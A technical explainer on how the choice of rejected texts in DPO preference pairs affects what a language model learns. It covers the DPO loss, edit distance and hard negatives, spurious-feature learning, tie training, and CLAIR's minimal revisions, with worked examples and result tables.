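# How the choice of rejected text in preference pairs shapes what a language model learns

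## How preference pairs are built and what training does with them

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good example answers. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two candidate texts. The candidate labeled "better" is called the chosen text, or positive, and the other is called the rejected text, or negative. Training raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one.

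A preference pair comes with no explanation of why one text is better, so the model can learn only from all the differences between the two, intended or not. Replacing the rejected text therefore changes what the model learns, even if the chosen text stays the same.

For example, a grammar corrector's prompt might contain the source sentence "The committee have agree to the plan on Monday". The chosen text is "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday", and one possible rejected text is the chosen sentence with "in Monday" at the end. The two texts differ only in the preposition. Because both have "agreed", the pair holds no information about the verb, although the verb was the mistake in the source.

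Most experiments on this subject use open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. It is mostly unknown how far their findings apply to the largest commercial models.

### The DPO loss

Most of those experiments use a training method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss, a number that training reduces.

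They started from the goal of the older method: a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. For any reward function r, a formula gives the model that meets this goal best:

```
π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives to text y after prompt x, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible texts. Solving the formula for the reward gives

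```
r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

and from here on only differences in reward matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, a judge picks the chosen text with probability σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both texts answer the same prompt, so Z(x) drops out of the subtraction. Put the model in training in the place of π*, take the negative logarithm, and the DPO loss for one pair is

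```
change(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)
loss      = −log σ( β · [ change(chosen) − change(rejected) ] )
```

Training averages this loss over all pairs. The term change(y) is the change in the log probability of text y since preference training began. It is zero for every text at the start, when the model and the reference are the same, so every pair starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whether its texts are near-duplicates or have nothing in common. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that a large β keeps the model close to the reference and a small one lets it move further.

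The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen text a log-probability of −12 and the rejected text −15. If training raises the chosen text to −10 and leaves the rejected text at −15, the difference is 2 and the loss is about 0.60. If the chosen text instead falls to −15 and the rejected text to −20, the difference and the loss are the same, but the chosen text is a twentieth as probable as it was under the reference model. Researchers call this fall in the chosen text's probability likelihood displacement, and Lambert illustrates it with a run on a 1-billion-parameter model.

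The same dependence shows in the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step. For one pair, the step is proportional to

```
w · [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ]
w = σ( β · [ change(rejected) − change(chosen) ] )
```

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down. The weight w starts at one half. It moves towards 1 if the rejected text becomes more likely relative to the chosen text, and towards 0 as training makes the rejected text relatively less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

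The choice of rejected text affects training through the bracket. A model computes the probability of a text by multiplying one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), and each factor depends on the tokens before it. In the grammar pair, both candidates begin "The committee agreed to the plan", so the factors for those six words are identical and cancel exactly. This leaves the probability of "on" against "in" at that point, and of "Monday" after each. If the rejected text differs at the first word, the factors no longer cancel this way, and the step also adjusts the probability of every later word.

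In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed that preference training can push a model further in the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected texts, even when imitating the chosen texts would have the opposite effect. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it with DPO on pairs in which a text with three headings was preferred to one with two. The average rose to 81.1, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading texts alone lowered it to 4.4. DPO left the average at 6.1 when both texts had three headings, and lowered it to 1.1 when the two-heading text was preferred. Most contrasts are harder to isolate than the number of headings, but the loss does not distinguish between differences a developer meant to teach and accidental ones.

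### Where the rejected text comes from

In their original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model and have people choose the better one. The other becomes the rejected text. Both answers are on-policy, meaning they come from the model being trained, at least as it was at the start. Later datasets often use a language model or a reward model instead of human judges. With either kind of judge, two samples from one model can be about equally good, which makes the label nearly random.

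Sampling more answers to each prompt and pairing the best with the worst widens the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected texts. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for two open models from the Japanese group LLM-jp. The developers sampled four answers to each prompt, and a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen text and the lowest-scoring the rejected text, with up to two rejected texts if several tied for last. The developers kept a prompt only if the best answer scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points. Safety prompts had a five-point scale and looser limits. To reduce the influence of length, the developers also removed pairs in which one text was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131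 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Apart from the length limit, these rules control only the gap in quality, so the two texts may be worded similarly or very differently.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes developers who did consider wording, though only that of the chosen text. They wanted the model to refuse certain requests, and the rejected text was the model's own answer. For the chosen text, they compared a refusal written by a person with one the same model produced under a special system prompt, and they adopted the model's. The report's short account gives no reason, but a human refusal differs from the model's answer in style as well as substance, while two texts by the same model differ mostly in whether they refuse.

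Preference pairs can be built more cheaply without a judge. Geng and colleagues took chosen texts from a small model and rejected texts from a still smaller one in the same family, for instance the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, using model size as a proxy for quality. Over a suite of 11 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data had required about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. The weakness of this method is that it labels each text by which model wrote it, without checking the text's quality. The smaller model's answer is sometimes as good as the larger model's or better, which makes the rejected text a false negative. Any consistent difference in style between the two models also recurs throughout the data.

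*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, combines the approaches. Some of its pairs match an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For others, a pool of models wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 judged them. Updating this pool with better models did not help at first. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks with the new data and 55.5 with the previous generation's. The developers suspected that the answers had all become too good to provide a useful contrast. Making sure that every prompt also had answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised it to 57.4. These results concern the gap in quality between answers, which is separate from how much their wording differs, since changing one word can ruin an answer and two equally good answers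 can have almost no phrases in common.

Other methods make a pair by editing. A developer can deliberately damage a good answer, as in the "in Monday" example above, though Geng and colleagues mention such targeted corruptions only as an idea for future work. A stronger model can also improve a draft written by the model in training, and the original draft becomes the rejected text. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built their pairs this way in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In a rewriting task, the rejected text can be the unedited source, which is already in the prompt.

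Editing tends to keep the two texts close, but the rejected text may still be something the model would not write. A rejected draft is the model's own work, and a rejected source text is what a model produces when it copies its input. An artificial error, however, may be one the model never makes, in which case the pair corrects a fault the model doesn't have.

### Edit distance and hard negatives

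Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, puts a number on closeness. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The unit can be a word, a character or a token. To compute it, write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i units of one text and the first j units of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and

```
D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1,  D(i, j−1) + 1,  D(i−1, j−1) + m )
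```

where m is 0 if the two units at positions i and j are the same and 1 if they are not. The options inside the minimum are a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution (free if the units match). A program fills in the values from the beginnings of the texts to their ends, and the last one is the distance.

In the grammar example, the word-level distance between the source text and the chosen text is 2, since one edit deletes "have" and another replaces "agree" with "agreed". The character-level distance is 6, with five deletions for "have" and the space after it and one insertion for the "d". Papers use different units, so their figures are not directly comparable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count characters, while Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, count tokens.

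Huang and Goyal also report how far apart ordinary pairs are. When they drew five answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and paired the best with the worst, the two texts were 427 token edits apart on average. When the answers came from two different models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the average was 542. Near negatives, which closely resemble the chosen text, are therefore rare among long sampled answers unless someone edits or selects for them. Short outputs can be much closer, and two attempts at correcting the same sentence may well differ by a single word.

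A hard negative is one that is difficult to tell from the chosen text. This difficulty is easily confused with nearness. The idea predates preference training and comes from contrastive learning, in which a model learns to place matching items close together and other items far apart. For example, it might learn to separate photographs of one person from photographs of strangers. Randomly picked strangers soon become too easy and add almost nothing to training, so researchers looked for ones the model still confused with that person. Builders of document search systems similarly used passages that shared many words with a question but were assumed not to answer it. They found that some of these passages did answer the question, which made them false negatives.

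Near negatives are often hard, but edit distance depends only on the two texts, while difficulty also depends on the model. For example, "In Monday" is one edit away from the chosen text, but a competent model already gives it a much lower probability. The analogy with search is also limited because a search model only ranks existing texts, while a language model has to write them. Training that lowers the probability of a negative can therefore also lower the probability of similar texts that the model should keep writing.

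### One correction with three rejected texts

The grammar example can also include a distant negative, which is a rejected text that differs from the chosen one in many ways. The chosen text in each row below is "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday", and capitalization doesn't count toward the distances.

| Rejected text | Word-level distance | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Source: "The committee have agree to the plan on Monday" | 2 | "agreed" against "have agree" |
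| Near negative: "The committee agreed to the plan in Monday" | 1 | "on" against "in" before a weekday |
| Distant negative: "On Monday everyone was happy with the decision" | 8 | a faithful sentence against one with a different meaning |

Only the pair with the source text contains the error that the corrector has to fix. Even that pair is consistent with more than one rule. "Have agree" lacks the participle ending, and "have agreed" would still be awkward with "on Monday". The preferred text also drops the plural verb after "committee", which British usage allows. A model can't distinguish these rules from a single pair and would need many others to do so.

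The near negative trains the corrector to keep a preposition that was already correct in the source. This helps if the corrector tends to replace correct prepositions with wrong ones, but it doesn't help with the verb.

The distant negative is grammatical. It shares "on", "Monday" and "the" with the chosen text, but in an order that saves no edits, so its distance is the full 8. Its faults are that it omits the committee and its plan and describes a mood instead of an agreement. Training on this pair therefore teaches faithfulness to the source, not grammar. A corrector that copied its input unchanged, including "have agree", would avoid every fault in this rejected text.

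Researchers disagree about which kind of pair to build. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues favour near negatives, rejected texts that differ little from the chosen ones, because they leave fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. Others would avoid them because they argue that training can hardly widen the gap in probability between two texts that share most of their tokens without making both less probable. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) would focus on the chosen text first, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that its quality largely decides the outcome and that the quality of the rejected text matters much less.

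## How a pair can teach the wrong contrast

Researchers agree that DPO also teaches the model unintended differences between the chosen and rejected texts. If the chosen texts are usually longer, the model learns to write longer answers. Length is then a spurious feature, a property that tends to accompany the chosen text but does not make it better.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much weight a spurious feature receives. The calculation is for a model far simpler than a language model, but it gives a formula whose inputs, apart from the constant β, are averages over the preference pairs.

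### DPO as logistic regression

Suppose we describe each answer to a prompt with a few numbers, called features, such as its accuracy, length and number of headings. A log-linear policy has one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and gives the answer a probability proportional to the exponential of that sum.

Write θ for the change in the weights since the reference model, and d for the features of the chosen text minus those of the rejected text. The DPO loss depends on change(chosen) − change(rejected), and for this model that quantity is just θ·d, each weight change times the matching difference, summed over the features. The constant of proportionality cancels. The loss for one pair becomes

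```
loss = −log σ( β θ·d )
```

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers. Here the outcome is which text the judge chose, and the only inputs are the differences between the two texts, so a feature that both texts have to the same degree has no effect on the prediction.

Call β θ·d the score gap. Each training step moves θ in the direction of d, by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(score gap). For small gaps a straight line approximates this quantity well, and the average gradient over all pairs is then easy to write down:

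```
1 − σ(z)          ≈  1/2 − z/4
average gradient  ≈  −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ
```

The vector μ lists the average difference in each feature. The matrix Σ holds the average product of every two differences, with the average squares on its diagonal. Training settles where the gradient is zero, which gives

```
Σθ = (2/β) μ
```

An ordinary least-squares fit that targets a score gap of 2 for every pair gives the same equation. The line 1/2 − z/4 reaches zero at that gap, so the approximate loss has no gradient there, whereas the real loss has a gradient that shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

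### A worked example

Take two features, quality and style, and let the style be a formal tone that has no bearing on quality. In 60% of the pairs the chosen text is one unit better and one unit more formal, a difference of (1, 1). In 20% the texts are equally good and the chosen one is only more formal, (0, 1). In the last 20% it is only better, (1, 0). The average difference is 0.8 for both features, the average squares are also 0.8, and the average product of the two differences is 0.6. With q for the quality weight and s for the style weight, the equation becomes

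```
0.8 q + 0.6 s = 1.6/β
0.6 q + 0.8 s = 1.6/β
so  q = s ≈ 1.14/β
```

Training gives style exactly as much weight as quality. When the better text has a plain tone and the worse one has a formal tone, the learned preferences for quality and formal tone cancel, so training has not made the model any more likely to prefer the better text.

If a developer instead holds style equal within every pair, all style differences are zero, so the style weight receives no gradient and keeps its value from the reference model. The quality weight rises to 2/β because style no longer accounts for part of the preference. Style and quality are harder to separate in a real language model, where features share parameters and a training step that changes one may also change another.

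The straight-line approximation of σ becomes less accurate as score gaps grow, and these numbers give gaps of 1.14 for the pairs that differ in one feature and 2.29 for those that differ in both. Moya and colleagues put the approximation's error below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2. At 2.29 it gives a probability above 1. In their simulations, the formula underestimated the spurious weights when gaps were large, until they corrected for the flattening of σ. In this example, the exact loss has no finite solution. No difference is negative, so the loss keeps falling as both weights grow, and they grow until training stops. The two weights still stay equal at every step, because quality and style enter the example symmetrically.

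### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Solving the second line of the equation for the style weight shows the two ways in which it can become nonzero. Write μ_s for the average style difference, Σ_ss for its average square and Σ_qs for the average product of the quality and style differences. Then

```
s = [ (2/β) μ_s − Σ_qs q ] / Σ_ss
```

Moya and colleagues call the first route mean bias. It occurs whenever the chosen texts have more of the style on average than the rejected texts, so that μ_s is not zero. In the worked example, mean bias alone would have given style a weight of 2/β, but the overlap with quality reduces it to 1.14/β.

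The second route, correlation leakage, needs no average difference in style. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen text is two units better and one unit more formal, and in the other half it is one unit better and one unit less formal. The judge shows no overall leaning towards formality, so μ_s is zero, but the equation still gives quality a weight of 1.33/β and style a weight of −0.67/β. In the least-squares reading, quality alone cannot bring both groups to a score gap of 2, because the quality difference in the first group is twice that in the second. A negative style weight lowers the first group's gap and raises the second's, so that both reach 2. The model therefore learns to score formal texts lower, although the judge showed no such preference.

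The paper's theorem is that either route makes the spurious weight nonzero "generically", meaning except where the two terms cancel exactly. They cancel in the familiar case where a judge compares texts on quality alone, with the occasional errors that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the features capture quality completely. With enough pairs, logistic regression then recovers the judge's weights, including a zero for style, even when style and quality are closely correlated.

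A spurious weight therefore lasts only if conditions depart from this ideal. In the first example, the judge always chose the more formal of two equally good texts. In the second, the judge never made a mistake, even when the texts were close in quality. Short training is another departure. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature, so style gains weight immediately if the chosen texts have more of it. A brief run may end before later steps remove that weight.

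Huang and Goyal found a similar tendency in ordinary preference data. They compared how chosen and rejected texts differed in several training sets with how a model's answers changed after training on each. These differences and changes had similar distributions, for both task-relevant and irrelevant features. The more prominent a difference was in the pairs, the more the model picked it up. Some ways of building pairs put the same irrelevant difference into almost every pair. One is to have a stronger model write all the chosen texts, as in the "Stronger Preferred" dataset of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

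### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The pairs affect the formula only through the averages μ and Σ. Collecting ten times as many pairs by the same method gives more precise estimates of the same averages, so the style weight stays the same.

A spurious weight does little harm while the correlation that produced it holds. In the worked example, the average score gap is about 1.83, and half of it comes from style. If formal texts become the worse ones as often as they used to be the better ones, the half from style changes sign and the average gap falls to zero.

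Moya and colleagues therefore split a model's shortfall after such a change into two parts. One comes from training on a limited number of pairs and shrinks as pairs are added. The other comes from the difference between the training pairs and the new situation, and would remain even with infinite data. To check this, they trained log-linear models on 200 to 50,000 simulated pairs and then reversed the correlation. Accuracy on new pairs of the original kind improved somewhat with more data, but accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

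### Tie training

Because the problem comes from the averages, Moya and colleagues propose changing them by adding another kind of pair. A developer finds or writes two answers that are equally good but differ in some irrelevant way. Their example is a short hotel recommendation and the same recommendation with a detailed list of amenities. The developer labels one answer as chosen at random, with equal odds, then mixes these tied pairs into the ordinary ones and trains with the usual DPO loss.

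The coin toss matters because always choosing the shorter text would teach brevity. With random labels, longer and shorter texts win equally often, so the chosen and rejected texts in the ties do not differ on average. The ties still have an effect, because a wrong prediction raises the loss more than a right one lowers it. With the style weight of 1.14/β from the worked example, a tie whose texts are one unit of formality apart has a loss of 0.28 if the coin picks the formal text and 1.42 if it picks the plain one, an average of 0.85. With a style weight of zero, the loss would be 0.69 either way. The ties therefore push the style weight toward zero. They do not directly change the quality weight, because their texts do not differ in quality.

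Every tie contains a false negative. This is normally a defect, but here the labels are random, so the model doesn't learn a preference in either direction from the ties.

If ties make up 30% of the data in the worked example, the formula gives a style weight of 0.51/β instead of 1.14/β, and the quality weight rises from 1.14/β to 1.61/β. If the texts in each tie are also two units of formality apart, the style weight drops to 0.19/β. Ties with a larger spurious difference lower the style weight more, just as two distant points give a better estimate of a slope than two close ones.

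Moya and colleagues tested the formula in simulations, using ties whose spurious differences had five times the variance of those in the ordinary pairs. According to the formula, 30% ties should cut the spurious weights to about a third of their former size, and the measured reduction followed the predicted curve. The weights on the genuine features also moved closer to what the model would have learned from those features alone.

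### Tests on neural networks

A log-linear policy is given its features, but a neural network has to learn them. To test this harder case, Moya and colleagues generated items with a hidden quality and gave each item some features that reflected its quality and others that were only correlated with it. A fixed random network then mixed the two kinds of features together, and a second small network learned to score the mixed items from preference pairs.

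When the spurious correlation was reversed, this network picked the better item only about 25% of the time, much worse than guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no difference. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, but only once the training set was fairly large. The setting was harsh because the published parameters gave one spurious feature much less noise than the genuine ones (0.15 against 1.0), so the training data favored relying on it.

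The test on a language model used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The model had to read descriptions of two hotels and pick the better one for a particular traveller. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined the right choice. The descriptions also contained irrelevant details such as the street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the 5,000 training pairs, these details were almost perfectly correlated with the hotel's true quality, with a correlation strength of 0.99, although the labels depended on quality alone.

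The researchers tested the model with the correlation intact, removed and reversed. They also compared two kinds of tie, each making up 30% of the training data. In one, the irrelevant details still followed any small difference in quality that remained. In the other, one hotel, chosen at random, got the highest values for the irrelevant details and the other got the lowest.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
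|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties whose details follow quality | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties whose details are at opposite extremes | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties with extreme contrasts raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by more than 22 points without lowering it on the original task. The irrelevant details still had some influence, since a model that ignored them entirely should do about equally well in all three tests. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data, half the gain when they made up 50%.

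### The limits of tie training

All this evidence comes from synthetic data, where the researchers knew the spurious features because they had planted them. In the hotel task, those features belong to the options in the prompt, so the experiment does not test the more common worry that a model learns to copy the tone or layout of the chosen answers.

Building ties for real data is harder because someone has to decide that two answers are equally good. A judge biased toward formal prose will tend to rate a weak formal answer and a strong plain one as equal. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties also work, provided the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious difference. They leave open how much mismatch the method can tolerate and how to produce ties at scale.

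*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It creates each tie by applying a known change to a chosen text that should alter its style but not its quality, then selects which ties to use. The model first trains on the ordinary pairs. If it then scores the two texts in a tie equally, training on that tie changes nothing. Under the assumptions of the paper's theory, the most useful ties on average are those with the largest score gap in either direction, and finding them requires only the probabilities that the model and the reference model give each text. In tests that included language models, a selected set of ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random set.

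Selection also matters because ties can do harm. Suppose a model overvalues length and slightly undervalues formality. Given a tie between a long formal text and a short plain one, it prefers the long one. Training on the tie lowers both weights, so the model undervalues formality even more. In the theory, some ties even raise the model's overall reliance on spurious features. Making ties also assumes that the developer can name a spurious feature and alter it without changing anything else, which is easier for headings than for flattery.

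### A comparison of training methods

The theory concerns preference training, but a spurious pattern in the chosen texts could mislead other methods too. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which never uses the rejected texts, and with KTO, which learns from texts individually marked as good or bad. They planted nine patterns in training data for three kinds of task, in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained and tested 162 models, all versions of Llama 3 with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, so the comparison extends well above the usual size range.

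Some patterns attached an unnecessary marker to the chosen text, such as a date or a particular word. Others narrowed the range of chosen answers, for example by including only arithmetic problems whose answer was between 1 and 5. The table shows the average accuracy over the three model sizes for four of the nine patterns, with 10% and 90% of the data affected.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
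|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document; chosen answers are all "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions about a document; chosen answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Arithmetic; correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Writing under constraints; chosen texts use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

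Fine-tuning collapsed when nearly all the answers the model imitated were "no answer", yet it improved when nearly all the arithmetic answers were small numbers. It was the most accurate method on most of the document questions, but DPO and KTO were well ahead in arithmetic. Two further writing tasks were so hard that most models scored close to zero, whatever the pattern.

DPO's accuracy changed by no more than 3 points for any of the nine patterns. This is only tentative evidence against the theory, because DPO ran for one pass over the data, while fine-tuning ran for three with a learning rate nearly seven times as high. The results include no scores for the models before training, so we can't tell whether DPO kept the models from learning the patterns or just changed the models very little.

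Shuieh and colleagues also used a different measure of success from the one in the hotel experiment. They tested the models on a broader range of problems than the models had trained on and scored whether each answer was correct, so a model that had learned to add a pointless date to every answer could still get full marks. Some of the planted markers were also not clearly spurious. In the published example of the date pattern, the chosen answer contains a date because the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut.

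### Checks before training

A developer can look for unintended contrasts before training. The simplest checks catch broken pairs. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical textbook, recommends checking for blank or identical texts, duplicates, odd lengths and answers attached to the wrong prompt. It also recommends keeping all the pairs from one prompt or conversation together in either the training or the validation data. Otherwise a model can do well in validation by recognizing near-copies of its training data.

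A second check concerns the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of public DPO datasets, scored both texts of each pair with a reward model and compared the result with the recorded preference. Disagreement can point to false negatives. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the reward model may share a bias toward length or formatting with the judge that made the labels.

The most direct check is to see whether surface features alone predict which text the judge chose. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, define the accuracy of such a prediction for a single feature that a text either has or lacks. The same calculation works for an amount, such as length:

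```
accuracy = P(chosen text has more of it) + ½ · P(both have the same amount)
```

A spurious feature should predict the chosen text with an accuracy of one half, the same as a coin toss. If the accuracy is below one half, the opposite feature (such as "fewer headings") predicts the chosen text. In the worked example, style has an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which would alert the developer before training. This kind of imbalance is a particular danger when one model writes all the chosen texts and another writes all the rejected ones.

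Curci and colleagues point out that the check also has to be run within each type of prompt. Suppose that 70% of the chosen texts and 30% of the rejected ones have headings when the prompt is about mathematics, and that the reverse is true for programming. If the dataset has equal numbers of both types of prompt, headings predict the chosen text exactly half the time overall. But a model that can tell mathematics from programming can use headings to predict the chosen text 70% of the time in each subject.

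This check can't detect leakage. In the earlier example, the chosen text is more formal in half the pairs and less formal in the other half, so formality has an accuracy of one half but still ends up with a negative weight. To find leakage, a developer needs some estimate of how much better each chosen text is, such as the reward margin, which is the gap between the scores a reward model gives the two texts. If the difference in formality tends to grow or shrink with the reward margin, the pairs can teach something about formality even though neither side is more formal on average.

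Limits on individual pairs don't replace a check on the whole dataset. If the chosen text were always 1.2 times as long as the rejected text, every pair would pass LLM-jp-4's 1.5-fold length limit, but length would still predict the choice every time.

Some surface features go with quality for good reason, so an accuracy above one half is not always a fault. A complete solution to a mathematics problem, for example, is often longer than one that breaks off. In the grammar example, correcting "have agree" to "agreed" shortens the sentence by one word. If most corrections in the data delete words, "choose the shorter text" will predict the label well. Even if all the deletions are right, the corrector could then learn to delete words that belong in the sentence. The developer can guard against this by adding pairs in which the right correction inserts a missing word and the rejected text leaves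 it out.

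## The case for near-identical negatives

A developer can only check a dataset for unintended contrasts that someone has thought of. Near-identical negatives may also protect against contrasts nobody has thought of, because if the chosen and rejected texts are almost the same, there is little left for the model to learn by accident.

In the grammar example, the source sentence "The committee have agree to the plan on Monday" may break several rules at once, and the pair doesn't show which one matters. If the rejected text is instead "The committee has agreed to the plan on Monday", the participle is right and the verb is singular, so it differs from the chosen text only in using "has agreed", which is awkward with a past date, instead of "agreed". The rejected text is still one word longer, so the pair also fits the rule "shorter is better". But a developer can rule out one coincidence like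 this with a few other pairs, while ruling out ten is much harder.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, meaning that training must identify which of the differences made the chosen text better. In the log-linear model described earlier, the first training step on a pair changes the weight of every feature that differs between its texts. If ten features differ and only one matters, nine of those changes are mistakes, whereas a pair that differs only in the feature that matters produces none. The mistakes cancel out over the dataset only if the irrelevant differences favour each side equally often, and even then it takes many pairs.

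There is also an argument about efficiency. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that near pairs lie close to the decision boundary, where the model scores both texts equally, and that each update on such a pair therefore gains more information. They don't derive this, but the statistics of logistic regression support part of it. For a pair whose texts differ by d in a single feature and have a score gap of z, the information about that feature's weight is

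```
information = β² · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)) · d²
```

The product σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is 0.25 when the gap z is zero and about 0.018 when z is 4, so a pair the model already ranks confidently contributes about a fourteenth as much as one it can't rank.

The same formula limits the argument. Information also grows with the square of the difference between the two texts, so a pair becomes less informative as its texts become more alike in the quality the developer wants to teach. In DPO, the score gap starts at zero for every pair. Near pairs can gain an advantage only later, if the gaps of distant pairs grow faster and those pairs lose influence on training. The ideal pair would differ a lot in the intended quality and in nothing else, so similar wording helps only to the extent that it removes other differences.

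### Minimal revisions of a model's own answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argued for near-identical negatives and built a method on that argument, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The model in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, then receives the prompt and answer, with instructions to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer". The revision should be clearer, more correct and more engaging, but copy everything that needs no correction. It becomes the chosen text, and the original answer becomes the rejected text. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

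In their published example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer at one point puts the number of Paris restaurants at two, and the revision corrects this to three. The revision also drops Llama's closing question and adds a passage about Paris as a culinary capital, probably because the instructions asked for a more engaging answer. A model trained on this pair therefore learns livelier prose along with the correct count.

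To test the method, the researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs. The table shows how they made the pairs and how similar the two texts in each pair were on average. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that appear in both texts as a percentage of those that appear in either.

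| Dataset | Chosen text | Rejected text | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama answers | The worse one | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers by other models | The worse one | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.35 | 1,607 |

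CLAIR's pairs are the closest on both measures, but they are far from identical. Their average edit distance is only 12% below that of the on-policy pairs, which are two answers sampled from Llama, so comparing these two datasets is a weak test of the effect of closeness. CLAIR and Stronger Preferred differ much more in closeness.

### Results on MixEval-Hard

The researchers trained Llama on each dataset for 18 passes and tested it after every pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August one.

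They compared DPO with three other preference losses, two of them their own. APO-zero explicitly pushes the chosen text's probability up and the rejected text's down, while APO-down pushes both down, the rejected text's further. The third, KTO-pair, adapts KTO to pairs. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the chosen texts alone. The table shows the gain in percentage points at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the June result first and the August result second.

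| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 / +5.05 | +2.15 / +4.65 | +7.65 / +5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | +0.65 / +2.70 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 / +5.20 | +2.45 / +5.05 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +3.65 / +4.25 | +0.65 / +4.20 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 / +4.30 | −1.00 / +4.05 | +0.80 / +4.65 | +2.70 / +4.80 | −1.95 / +2.85 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.20 / +2.25 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / +1.65 | +2.45 / +5.05 |

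Some of the June fine-tuning figures look like misprints. The best checkpoint score for the off-policy data is lower than the reported mean of −1.63, which is impossible. The CLAIR and on-policy results are identical, including their means and standard deviations.

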